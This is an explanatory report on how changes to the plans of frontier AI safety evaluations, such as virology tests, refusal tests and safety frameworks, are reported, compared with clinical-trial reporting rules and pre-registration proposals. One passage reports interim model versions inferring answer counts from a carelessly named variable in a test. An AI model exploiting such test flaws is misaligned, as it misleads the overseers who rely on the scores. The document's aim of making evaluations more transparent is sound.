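# Reporting protocol deviations and dropped analyses in frontier AI safety evaluations

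## What a safety evaluation consists of and where its plan can change

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Before releasing a new model, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it refuses harmful requests. The developer publishes the results alongside the model in a document called a system card, which can run to well over a hundred pages. Outside bodies do some of the testing. These third-party evaluators include METR, Apollo Research, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks.

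In the industry process described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers first name the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards. They then test whether a model has any of them and use the results to choose safeguards or further testing. An evaluation plan is what the testers decide before they begin: which model to test, which tasks to use, how to score them, and what result would count as alarming.

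These plans are often disrupted. The developer may still be changing the model while others test it, and testers have little time. SecureBio, for example, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), warns that this pressure makes errors and misjudgments more likely.

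### One test, taken apart

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a useful example because several organisations use it and report it differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version with 322 questions, written and reviewed by virologists, about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Each question sets out a scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements, from which the model must pick out all the true ones. Many decisions had to be made before GPT-6 Astra's score of 55.78% could be reported.

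A safety evaluation begins with choosing which versions of a model to test. Developers save snapshots of the model at different points in training, and often keep a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards and so shows what the model can do when it does not refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports biological tests run on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and uses the highest score on each test to estimate the model's maximum capability. If one of those snapshots is dropped during the evaluation, the reported score can only stay the same or fall.

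The task set can change too. SecureBio has produced a second version of the virology test, VCT-v2, which is harder to pass by shortcuts, and an evaluator might switch to it partway through an evaluation. The switch would have made little difference for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57.8% on the old version and 57.7% on the new, according to SecureBio's own results, which OpenAI includes in its card. OpenAI made a larger change to ProtocolQA, a published test of laboratory troubleshooting, by turning 108 of its multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, which are harder. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but complain that developers sometimes alter published tests significantly without clearly explaining how.

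Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more. In an RNA design task that Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, Claude Sonnet 5 did better on every metric under richer conditions. The standard conditions allowed two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the units of text a model processes). The richer conditions allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and included eight graded reports from another model's earlier attempts. An evaluator who planned a generous budget for the virology questions and cut it as the deadline approached could easily report a lower score for the same model.

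The number of attempts can also change. SecureBio runs the virology test at least ten times per model. Stopping after three would make the estimated average noisier but would not change its expected value. On tests where a single success is enough, however, the number of attempts affects the expected score. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds one time in five scores 20% with one attempt, 67% with five and 89% with ten. OpenAI uses this type of rule on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts gains complete control of the program.

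The grader decides what counts as a right answer. On the virology test, a response earns credit only if it includes every true statement and no false one, so a model that judges five of six statements correctly scores zero. Under a partial-credit rule, it would score 0.83. A tester who switched to partial credit midway would raise nearly every score without any change in the model. The scores would also no longer be comparable with those of the human experts, who were graded under the stricter rule.

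A metric turns the graded answers into one figure, and it is hard to decide how to count refusals, because a model that declines to answer a virology question may still know the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 55.78% if refusals count as failures and 63.11% if they count as successes, which implies that the model refused about 24 of the 322 questions. SecureBio leaves refusals out of the calculation, which would give roughly 60% on OpenAI's numbers.

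All three figures are far above what experts score, so how refusals are counted does not change the conclusion for this test. It does for another test in the same card, which has 60 questions on tacit laboratory knowledge and an alarm level of 80%. Counting the model's 16 refusals as failures gives a score of 63.33%, below the alarm level, while counting them as successes gives 90%, above it.

The alarm levels for the virology test come from the scores of 36 human virologists, who averaged 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounds that up to 31%, treats it as the 80th percentile, and uses it as an "indicative threshold". Anthropic uses the average, 22.1%, as its benchmark of "notable capability". A model that scored 25% would therefore exceed Anthropic's level but not OpenAI's. Either choice is defensible, but a tester who planned to use the average would have trouble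 justifying a switch to the 80th percentile after seeing a score of 25%.

Such a score only indicates whether a model may have reached the actual threshold, the level of capability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has a "High" level for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is CB-1, and its CB-2 level concerns novel weapons. OpenAI ran four tests bearing on "High", found three results above their indicative thresholds, and treated GPT-6 Astra as High as a precaution. If refusals had counted as failures, only two results would have been above. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision, which affects the safeguards a model is released with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company judged the model to have CB-1 but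 not CB-2 capabilities and released it with expanded biological safeguards.

The rule for turning scores into a decision can also change. A developer might plan to act if any one test exceeds its threshold, then later require a majority of tests to exceed theirs, even though every answer, grade and score stays the same.

### Which way a score reassures

A change that raises a score can be reassuring or worrying, depending on the test.

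A low score on the virology questions is reassuring because the model has less knowledge that could help an attacker, whereas on a refusal test a high score is reassuring. BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, mixes benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models, and responded correctly to 99% of the safe ones. Both numbers matter because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the high-risk prompts but be useless. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the two concerns.

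The wording of a metric can again reverse whether a higher or lower number is better. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also covers biological safeguards, but its metric is the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt, so a lower number is better.

A single set of tasks can serve as both kinds of test. Advanced Screening Evasion measures whether an AI agent can get genetic sequences past the checks that DNA synthesis companies run on orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a capability score of 69.8% for a version of the model stripped of its biological safeguards. It also gives refusal rates for versions that kept the model's own safeguards, tested with OpenAI's external filters off. The early version refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

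Anthropic's rule of reporting the highest score across snapshots is cautious on a capability test, but on a refusal test it would hide the weaker snapshots. Suppose three snapshots score 50%, 54% and 58% on the virology questions and refuse 70%, 85% and 95% of harmful requests. If the testers had planned to report the middle snapshot and switched to the highest score, the virology figure would rise from 54% to 58%, making the model look more dangerous, and the refusal figure would rise from 85% to 95%, making it look safer. Dropping the hardest items from each test would have the same effects.

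Extra refusals make a model look safer on both the refusal test and the capability test. The improvement on the refusal test may well be real. But if the capability test counts refusals as failures, the score drops even though the model still has the knowledge, and anyone who finds a way past the refusal can get it. A reader who learns only that the testers "updated the model during testing" cannot tell which of these things happened.

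### Four kinds of change

Readers of system cards meet several sorts of change and tend to lump them together.

A deviation is a departure from the plan in what the testers did, analysed or reported. Claude Sonnet 5's card describes a clear example from a long virology task in which the model could consult public sequence databases. Those services limited its requests, and 3.33% of trials ran without a service that would have helped. The model scored 0.79, against a benchmark of 0.80 for notable capability. Anthropic does not consider the difference meaningful for its CB-1 assessment.

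If the score is a plain average over trials, closing a gap of 0.01 would take an average gain of about 0.3 on the affected trials, which is not far-fetched. The deviation could therefore have changed the result on this task, which makes it material. It did not change the decision, because Anthropic applied CB-1 protections anyway. Readers can work this out only because Anthropic reported the cause of the failure and the share of trials affected.

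An amendment is a change to the plan that the testers decide on and record before they do the affected work. The closest example in the GPT-6 Astra card is OpenAI's decision to retire two older tests of biological design in favour of three new ones. OpenAI says it was already working on replacing them before it began testing Astra, which suggests an amendment, but it also says that transcripts from one of the old tests contributed to the decision. In those transcripts, some interim versions of a model had inferred from a carelessly named variable how many correct answers each question had. The card does not include the date of the decision or the date when OpenAI read the transcripts, so readers cannot tell whether the retirement was an amendment or a deviation. The distinction matters little here because OpenAI published the old results one last time, and Astra scored 0.0% on the test with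 the carelessly named variable, against an indicative threshold of 30%.

Developers can correct evaluation results after publication. The GPT-6 Astra card appeared on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because the earlier runs had been misconfigured, and it recorded the revision in the card's change log, a list of edits to the published document. The misconfiguration was presumably a deviation that nobody had spotted, and it came to light through the correction. A change log can list every edit and still omit every deviation that the testers knew about before publication, since those never required an edit.

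Finally, methods may change from one model's card to the next. OpenAI scored ExploitBench slightly differently for GPT-6 Astra than it had in the card for GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that the new method and updated test infrastructure raise scores a little. If OpenAI chose the new scoring before it tested Astra, it did not deviate from its plan, but a reader comparing the two cards could mistake the whole difference in scores for progress. A deviation can also occur when two cards describe identical methods, if the testers of the newer model planned a different method and then returned to the old one.

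To sort a change into one of these kinds, a reader needs to know what the plan was and when it changed. Pre-registration, or filing a time-stamped plan before testing begins, would show what the plan was, and clinical trials have long had rules for reporting the timing of changes. Developers have no general obligation to write system cards like trial reports, and many changes during testing are trivial. What does a reader need to know about these changes to judge the result?

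## How clinical trials report changes to their plans

Medical researchers have worked for decades on how to report changes to a study's plan. A drug trial can take years, and during that time patients may drop out, money may run short or another study may change what is worth measuring. A team that changes its plan partway through can bias the results towards the answer it hoped for, sometimes without noticing. Journals and regulators have therefore developed documents and reporting rules that let readers compare what a team planned with what it did.

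### From registration to final report

The main rules for published trial reports are in CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist dating from 1996 that journals around the world endorse. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasons for each of the 30 items in the latest version. The items on planning describe several documents with different deadlines.

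Before enrolling anyone, the team enters the basic facts of the trial in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which gives the trial a number and a date. Registers are meant to expose unpublished trials and results left out of published ones. But the entries are short and often leave a lot of room for interpretation.

The protocol is the full plan for a trial, covering who can take part, what treatment they get and which outcomes the team will measure, including the primary outcome, by which the trial is mainly judged. The committee that oversees the trial should sign off the protocol before the team assigns any participant to a treatment. A separate statistical analysis plan often sets out the calculations. The committee can sign this plan later, but should do so before the dataset closes for analysis. The team can therefore decide some of its statistical methods while the trial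 is running.

Both documents can change for good reasons, and each new version should record what changed, when and why. For drug trials in the United States, an ethics board must also approve changes to the protocol. *Protocol Deviations for Clinical Investigations of Drugs, Biological Products, and Devices* (2024), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), classifies a change made before this approval as a deviation, even if the team made it urgently to protect participants. This is stricter than the meaning of "amendment" in AI evaluation, because someone outside the team has to approve the change.

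The final report states where to find the registration, the protocol and the analysis plan, and it lists the important changes.

### Why the date of a change matters

Item 10 of the 2025 checklist covers important changes made after the trial began, including "any outcomes or analyses that were not prespecified, with reason". Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, list it among three items that they completely revised. In the 2010 version, item 6b covered only "any changes to trial outcomes after the trial commenced, with reasons". The addition of analyses matters because a team can measure exactly what it planned to measure and still get a different answer by calculating differently. For example, GPT-6 Astra's result on tacit laboratory knowledge changed depending on how refusals were counted.

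In the explanation, Hopewell and colleagues ask trial teams to report what they changed and when, because the risk of bias depends on what the team knew at that point. In many trials, the people running the study are blinded, meaning they do not know which participants are getting which treatment. A change made before the team breaks the blind is much less suspect than the same change made afterwards.

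One example is a trial whose primary outcome was death from any cause. The trial's monitoring board looked at the data without knowing who had received which treatment, and found that fewer people were dying than the team had expected, so the trial could not reach the statistical power it needed. The steering committee added a second primary outcome, which counted deaths together with hospital admissions for heart and circulatory problems. This was a large change, but the overall death rate could not show the committee which outcome would favour the treatment. If the committee had first seen that the treatment reduced admissions but not deaths, it could have chosen the new outcome because the treatment had already succeeded on it. The report might be worded the same way in both cases, apart from the date.

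A team running trials of eczema treatments raised its target from 200 participants to 303 in each trial. Research published elsewhere had suggested that the smallest meaningful difference in symptoms was smaller than the team had assumed, and detecting a smaller difference takes more participants. Readers can check this reason because it came from outside the trials.

Some changes are planned from the start. The protocol for an adaptive trial allows the team to make certain changes depending on the early results, such as dropping a treatment group or enlarging the sample. CONSORT treats these separately from unplanned changes, and authors have to make clear which is which.

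### Accounting for every participant

CONSORT also calls for a flow diagram of the trial's participants. For each group, the diagram gives the number of people randomly assigned to it, the number who received the intended treatment and the number in the analysis of the primary outcome. It also gives the number lost or excluded, with reasons.

An invented example shows why readers need these numbers. Suppose a team assigns 100 people to a drug and 100 to a placebo. Twenty people leave the drug group because of side effects, five leave the placebo group, and 60 of those who stay in each group recover. If the team analyses only those who stayed, the recovery rate is 75% (60 of 80) for the drug and 63% (60 of 95) for the placebo. If it counts everyone it assigned and treats those who left as not having recovered, both rates are 60% and the benefit disappears. Readers could not see this from the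 percentages alone, but the diagram shows how many people left each group, even when the team has chosen the more flattering analysis.

### When events disrupt a trial

Some disruptions are too big for one line of a checklist. The pandemic halted trials across the world in 2020, and in 2021 researchers published CONSERVE, an extension of CONSORT for trials that had to change because of events outside the team's control. It also extends SPIRIT, the equivalent checklist for protocols. *CONSERVE Checklists* (2026), a form completed for a recent trial, shows its four parts:

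- **Extenuating circumstances:** what happened, and why it qualifies as extenuating.
- **Important modifications:** why the changes are important, what the impacts and mitigating strategies were, and when each change took place.
- **Responsible parties:** who planned, reviewed and approved the changes.
- **Interim data:** whether results from the trial informed the changes and, if so, how the team used them and whether anyone looked at them by treatment group.

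The part on modifications separates the event's effects on the trial from the investigators' responses. A hospital's ban on research staff is a direct effect. Deciding which assessments to keep is a response, and it gives investigators much more room to favour the result they want. Similarly, when an AI evaluator loses half its budget, the cut may come from above, but the evaluator usually chooses which tests to drop.

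In *Research interrupted*, Reid, Molloy and colleagues (2022) applied CONSERVE to their own trial, CYCLE, while it was still running. CYCLE tests whether patients on ventilators in intensive care recover better if they pedal a bicycle fitted to the bed. In March 2020, all 15 active hospitals had to stop recruiting, when 197 of a planned 360 patients had enrolled. Twenty-six of the enrolled patients still had treatment or assessments to come.

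The coordinating centre emailed every hospital to find out which patients were due for what. It told staff to prioritise the primary outcome, a test of physical function three days after a patient leaves intensive care. It also wrote guidance for staff who now had to phone patients from home. When some hospitals resumed recruiting, the centre advised them to exclude patients with COVID-19, which changed who could enter the trial.

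To separate the pandemic's effects from ordinary losses, the team counted attempts. If a therapist tried to treat a patient who turned out to be too ill, the protocol already allowed for that. If nobody tried because the hospital had no staff or protective equipment to spare, the team recorded a deviation and the reason. Reid and colleagues report these counts for the patients still in the trial:

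| Task | Due | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine physiotherapy (days) | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Cycling (days) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Primary outcome (assessments) | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 90-day follow-up (assessments) | 17 | 17 | 15 |

The paper's summary is more favorable, reporting attempts at 100% of the intensive-care interventions. Staff did try each patient's assigned treatment at least once, but they attempted cycling, the treatment on trial, on only three of the five days. Half of the six primary outcomes are also missing, though only one of them because of the pandemic. These losses are small against 197 enrolled patients, and the claim of "minimal missing data" seems fair. Readers can check it because the paper gives the counts and reasons.

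CYCLE also had an interim analysis planned for its first 180 patients. The team finished it in September 2020, so its results could not have influenced the decisions made in March.

The pandemic disrupted other trials more severely. *A Series of Virtual Interventions for Chronic Lower Back Pain* describes a trial of massage and yoga that paused from March to August 2020. Twenty-five participants had finished before the pause, 13 came back afterwards and 17 did not. Reporting only that the trial had "paused during the pandemic" would have left out that more than half of the people it interrupted never returned. Trials have continued to use the CONSERVE checklist since the pandemic. *Sequential chemo-immunotherapy followed by standard versus reduced thoracic radiotherapy*, a recent lung-cancer trial, includes both a CONSORT 2025 and a CONSERVE checklist.

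### Which deviations regulators care about

Large trials depart from their protocols in many small ways, and regulators have had to decide which departures deserve attention. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug trials, defines a deviation broadly, as "any change, divergence, or departure from the study design or procedures" in the protocol. ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026) singles out important deviations, which are those that could seriously harm the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data, or the rights, safety or welfare of participants. The core of this guideline took effect in the European Union in July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*.

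The part about data is close to what "material deviation" means for an AI evaluation. The part about participants is mostly irrelevant when the subject is a model, but it would apply to a study in which people attempt a task with a model's help.

Under the ICH guideline, the sponsor (usually the company developing the drug) sets the criteria for which deviations count as important in each trial. The FDA draft recommends listing the types of important deviation in the protocol. This makes it harder for a sponsor to call a deviation unimportant after seeing how it changed the result, though the draft also lets sponsors update the list as data accumulate.

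The draft's examples of important deviations include enrolling someone who fails a key entry requirement, failing to collect data on a primary or secondary outcome, and breaking the blind early. A visit slightly outside its scheduled window would normally not count as important. A missing signature on a staff list is probably not a deviation, because protocols rarely go into that much detail. The FDA warns that treating such lapses as deviations inflates the deviation count. Sponsors should discuss the important deviations in the body of their submitted report and list every deviation in a data file that marks which ones they judged important. A reviewer who disagrees with the sponsor's sorting can then check the full list.

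ICH is stricter about changes to the analysis. Once a trial is unblinded, the sponsor should depart from the planned statistical analysis only in exceptional circumstances, and should document, justify and report any departure. ICH also advises that the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data as they come in, so that nobody can alter them without detection. An AI developer that tests its own model on its own servers usually has exclusive control of the test data.

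### Whether the rules work

Trials have a thorough system on paper, but they often don't comply with it. In the explanation, Hopewell and colleagues cite a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, in which 62% of the reports had changed, added or omitted at least one primary outcome. In a second group of 48 trials, the figure was 40%. None of the 150 reports mentioned the changes.

Those comparisons looked back at old trials. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes a project that tried to catch the problem as it happened and get it corrected. The team took every trial published over six weeks in late 2015 in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT. It compared each report with the protocol or register entry from before the trial began, and wrote to the journal whenever the two did not match. The test was lenient, because the team counted an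 outcome as correctly reported if the report declared the change, whatever the reason.

Even so, 58 of the 67 trials needed a letter. The reports gave 76% of the planned primary outcomes correctly and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, or more than five per trial. Researchers declared only about one in seven of the outcomes they added.

The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days, and the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published all of theirs, mostly or entirely online. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if the main results did not change. Several editors did not seem to know that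 CONSORT allows changes as long as the authors declare them.

The researchers who ran the trials did little better. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in a second *COMPare* paper, analysed replies from 20 trial teams and found inaccurate or problematic statements in nearly all of them. This finding deserves more caution than the counts because they were judging replies to their own criticism. One team, which had tested blood-pressure drugs, objected that it had fixed all its outcomes before anyone unblinded the data. That is a good argument that the changes did not bias the result, but it does not justify leaving them out of the report, since readers can consider the timing only if they know that something changed.

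COMPare's totals depend partly on how it counted outcomes. One trial team had measured the same symptoms at several time points without naming those points in advance. COMPare scored this as 21 undeclared outcomes, which the team thought absurd. The share of trials with at least one discrepancy is less sensitive to the counting method than the figure of 365. COMPare did not try to show that the switches made treatments look better. An earlier systematic review, summarised by Goldacre and colleagues, found eight studies of this question, and in half the trials the switching favoured statistically significant outcomes.

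All five journals endorsed CONSORT, so endorsement does not guarantee compliance, but it may still help. In the statement, Hopewell and colleagues cite a review by Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review drew on 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorse CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than trials in journals that do not.

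The CONSORT statement acknowledges that this does not prove cause and effect. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have more staff and stricter editors, and may attract more careful researchers, in which case their reports would have been better anyway. The review also measures how complete the reports are, and a report can fill in every item on the checklist without disclosing that the researchers replaced the primary outcome, which only a comparison with the original plan would reveal.

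The rule that trials must be registered has worked better than the rule about declaring changes. In 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would consider a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first participant. In the explanation, Hopewell and colleagues credit this policy with a substantial rise in registration, though some trials still go unregistered. Much of the difference between the two rules is probably due to the time each takes to check. An editor can check for a registration number and date in a minute, but COMPare's researchers needed between one and seven hours to check each trial's outcomes, and few editors will spend that long.

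### How far the analogy goes

Like drug companies, AI developers often run or pay for the tests of their own products. A systematic review of 75 studies of research methods, cited by Hopewell and colleagues, found that industry-funded studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than others. This suggests that readers should want to see the plan for an AI evaluation, although it does not show that AI developers slant their results.

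The most useful comparison is with non-inferiority trials. Most trials test whether a new treatment is better than an old one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new treatment is worse by no more than a set margin, which may be enough if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Careless work has opposite effects on the two designs.

Sloppiness in a non-inferiority trial can produce the result the company wants. Suppose the standard treatment cures 80% of patients, the new one cures 65%, and the margin, the most by which the new treatment may be worse, is 10 percentage points. The new treatment is 15 points worse and should fail. But if poor supervision leaves a third of the patients in each group on the other group's treatment, the cure rates become 75% and 70%. The gap shrinks to 5 points and, leaving aside sampling error, the new treatment passes. In an ordinary trial of a drug that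 really was 15 points better, the same mix-up would shrink the benefit to 5 points and hurt the company's case, so the company has a reason to run that trial well.

A dangerous-capability test is more like the non-inferiority trial, because the reassuring result is that the tester found nothing alarming. Broken tools, a small token budget and refusals counted as failures all lower the score, and the missing database service in Claude Sonnet 5's long virology task may have lowered it too. The resemblance is not exact, because a capability test usually compares one score with a fixed level instead of comparing two groups, and some mistakes raise the score, as the carelessly named variable in OpenAI's old biological design test could have done. But more kinds of mistakes lower the score than raise it. A reader can sometimes argue that a drug beat its rival despite flaws in the trial, but can't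 argue the same way when a model fails a flawed test of whether it can help build a weapon, because the flaws may have caused the failure.

AI evaluations are often easier to repair than clinical trials. A trial team that gives patients the wrong dose cannot start again with the same patients, but an evaluator who finds a misconfigured tool can often fix it, rerun the test the same day, and report both results. For many deviations, a rerun is more useful than an explanation. This does not apply to studies with human participants, which are slow and expensive, or to the longest agent tasks.

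Selective reporting is also easier when a test can be repeated quickly and cheaply, as AI evaluations often can. A drug company can withhold an unwelcome trial, but it can hardly run ten in a week and choose among them. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two points, the lowest of ten runs will on average be about three points below the true mean. An evaluator who published only that run would understate the model's ability without falsifying anything.

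The model being tested may also change. The FDA lists giving participants the wrong treatment as an example of an important deviation, but an AI developer may replace a model during testing precisely because the testers found a fault in it. Evaluators tend to see scores as soon as a run finishes, so there may be no blinded period in which they can change the plan without raising the suspicion that the results prompted the change. AI testing also has no general equivalent of the ethics board that must approve a change to a clinical trial before it takes effect.

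The starting point is the hardest part of trial reporting to carry over to AI evaluations. A trial clearly starts when the first participant enrols, and both registration and item 10 depend on that point. Developers test snapshots throughout training, often with tasks left over from earlier models, and they may already have a good idea of how the release version will score by the time they test it. Testers would have to say which run counted as the beginning before anyone could apply item 10 to an AI evaluation.

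## What counts as the plan of an AI evaluation

Most AI evaluations have no published plan that readers could use to check for deviations. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at 2025 system cards from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found very little about why the developers had chosen their tests, or whether they had run others and left them out. A reader who suspects a change has to compare the report with another document, which could be a pre-registered plan, the testers' internal plan, the developer's safety framework or the system card for the previous model.

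Suppose a team plans to run the virology test ten times on each of three snapshots, report the highest average and treat 22.1% as the alarm level. It instead tests two snapshots six times each and compares the result with 31%. In its card, the team reports the score, the number of runs and the 31% level, but doesn't mention any changes to the plan.

| Document compared with the card | Dropped snapshot | Six runs instead of ten | Higher alarm level |
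|---|---|---|---|
| Public pre-registered plan | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Internal test plan | Visible to staff | Visible to staff | Visible to staff |
| Safety framework | Not visible | Not visible | Visible only if the framework sets a level for this test |
| Previous model's card | Visible only as a difference between models | Visible only as a difference between models | Visible only as a difference between models |

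The first row assumes a detailed plan. If the team had registered only that it would "run the virology test on pre-release versions", readers would see none of the changes. Short entries in trial registers cause the same problem. A difference from the previous card may not be a deviation, as with OpenAI's new scoring of ExploitBench.

### Safety frameworks as plans

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require stronger safeguards and how the developer will check for those capabilities. It covers a series of models, so it rarely specifies the tasks, prompts or number of runs for any one model. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company described its main goal as turning high-level safety concepts into practical guidelines for fast-moving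 organisations.

Later that year, Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* reported the company's first review of how well it had followed the policy. The review found a few cases in which Anthropic had not met the full letter of the requirements. In one case, described in a copy of the announcement on a discussion forum, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff completed a set of evaluations three days late. The delay was a clear departure from the policy because the policy set a schedule.

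A change to the tests themselves would have been harder to identify. In the forum discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter said that the earlier policy had not fully specified any evaluation or suggested that Anthropic would design its evaluations before training a model. The commenter acknowledged that they might have misread the policy. If they read it correctly, Anthropic could have replaced one set of tasks with another and still complied.

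Outsiders knew about the late tests only because Anthropic disclosed them. By May 2024, Anthropic also had a policy that let employees anonymously report compliance concerns to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective from July 2026, describes its governance commitments as similar to the previous policy's. Under this version, Anthropic will publish Risk Reports with some redactions and aims to have credible independent parties review them. An anonymous complaint can alert the company to a skipped test, but readers will learn that the test was skipped only if the company or a reviewer discloses it.

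### Registering a plan before testing

PREP-Eval is a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, and Carro and colleagues believe it is the first to build in pre-registration. It has six phases:

1. Goals and objectives: the team decides what it wants to find out and what would count as success, and lists its resources and risks.
2. Evaluation design: it chooses its methods and specifies the analysis.
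3. Project plan: it writes the plan (step 3.1) and registers it (step 3.2).
4. Data collection: it runs any pilots and then the full tests.
5. Data analysis: it explores the data, carries out the planned analyses and checks them.
6. Conclusions and review: it draws conclusions, reviews the process, decides what to do next and completes the registration (step 6.4).

At step 3.2, the team submits its goals, design and plan to a time-stamped repository, leaving out sensitive or irrelevant details such as team members' names. The team can make the registration public or share it privately with a review board or a secure third party. At step 6.4, the team files its final report with the registration and explains any deviations. Carro and colleagues call these two steps the "desirable minimum". A team can also keep every version of the plan in a version-control system, which would show when each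 change happened.

The protocol allows many changes between the two steps. At step 5.1, after a first look at the data, the team may revise its analysis and its rules for excluding data if it documents why. Carro and colleagues consider deviations "completely acceptable" if the team can explain them clearly. The ICH guideline for drug trials is much stricter about changes to the analysis after unblinding. After seeing its model exceed an alarm level, a team can usually find a plausible reason to count refusals as failures. Readers therefore need to know when the change was made as well as why, but the checklist for step 6.4 does not specifically require dates.

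PREP-Eval also has teams list what could go wrong, including a loss of funding, and write a contingency plan for each risk. A team could register in advance which test it would drop first if its budget shrank. Dropping the test would still weaken the evidence, but the team would have chosen which test to drop before seeing the results. Adaptive trials similarly specify planned changes in advance.

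There is little evidence yet on how well PREP-Eval works. Carro and colleagues give six worked examples, five that apply the protocol to existing studies and one that is hypothetical. These show how to fill in the protocol but cannot show whether registering a plan reduces selective reporting. Carro and colleagues also think the protocol fits poorly with evaluations on very short timelines, which seems to rule out using it for much pre-release testing.

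The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats short timelines as a reason to pre-register. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it published in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute, explains that staff write, review and approve the experiments and a draft report of the results before they start setting up access to the model. The plan covers the risks, tasks, scoring and analysis, and the kind of headline claims AISI expects to make. It includes guidelines for elicitation but not the final prompts, tools and settings, which staff work out once they have access.

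Writing the plan before having the model is valuable because staff cannot yet fit the plan to the model's scores. But the stated aims are to agree on what the report will look like, save work during testing and leave time for quality checks. AISI mentions getting feedback from its research directors and external advisers, but does not mention publishing the plans or depositing them with another body. Readers therefore depend on AISI to tell them about deviations. Leaving out final prompts and settings is sensible, since nobody can tune them without the model, but it means that one of the largest influences on the score is only loosely planned.

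AISI also described three tiers of testing, as a work in progress. Quick automated tests come first, and surprising or concerning results trigger manual work and some expert testing. Further concerns can lead to several weeks of intensive testing, sometimes including studies with human participants. Under this plan, leaving out the human study is not a deviation if the earlier tests raised no concern. To tell a planned stop from a dropped test, readers would need to know which results trigger the next tier.

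### What reporting standards require

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, which are tests with a fixed list of tasks. It has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for partly satisfying it, and nothing otherwise. The points reflect how well the developer reported its tests, so a clear report of weak tests can still score highly.

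Under one criterion, a report earns minimum credit only if it states which test results or other evidence could have significantly changed the developer's conclusions. For full credit, it must also state whether the developer pre-registered these interpretations, either publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, the criterion lets a developer earn full credit while stating that it pre-registered nothing. That makes sense for a reporting standard, but it means full credit does not prove that a plan existed.

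McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a fictional developer that tells the UK and US government institutes in advance what would raise its model's risk rating. At least three of these five conditions must hold:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- Access to the model improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers, who try to defeat the safeguards, succeed at least 40% of the time.
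- Internal testing finds a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stronger safeguards.

With the rule on file, outsiders can work out how some dropped tests affect the rating. Suppose the developer cancels the study of novices to save money but still requires the model to meet three conditions. The model must now meet three of four instead of three of five, which makes the higher rating harder to reach. A reader who saw only the four remaining results could not tell that this had happened.

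The example fixes the rule for turning results into a decision, but not which snapshots the developer tests or how often it runs each benchmark. For full credit on another STREAM criterion, the report must give the score ranges that would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and state whether the developer set them before or after running the test. Developers may still change a pre-registered interpretation, but McCaslin and colleagues want them to acknowledge the change explicitly.

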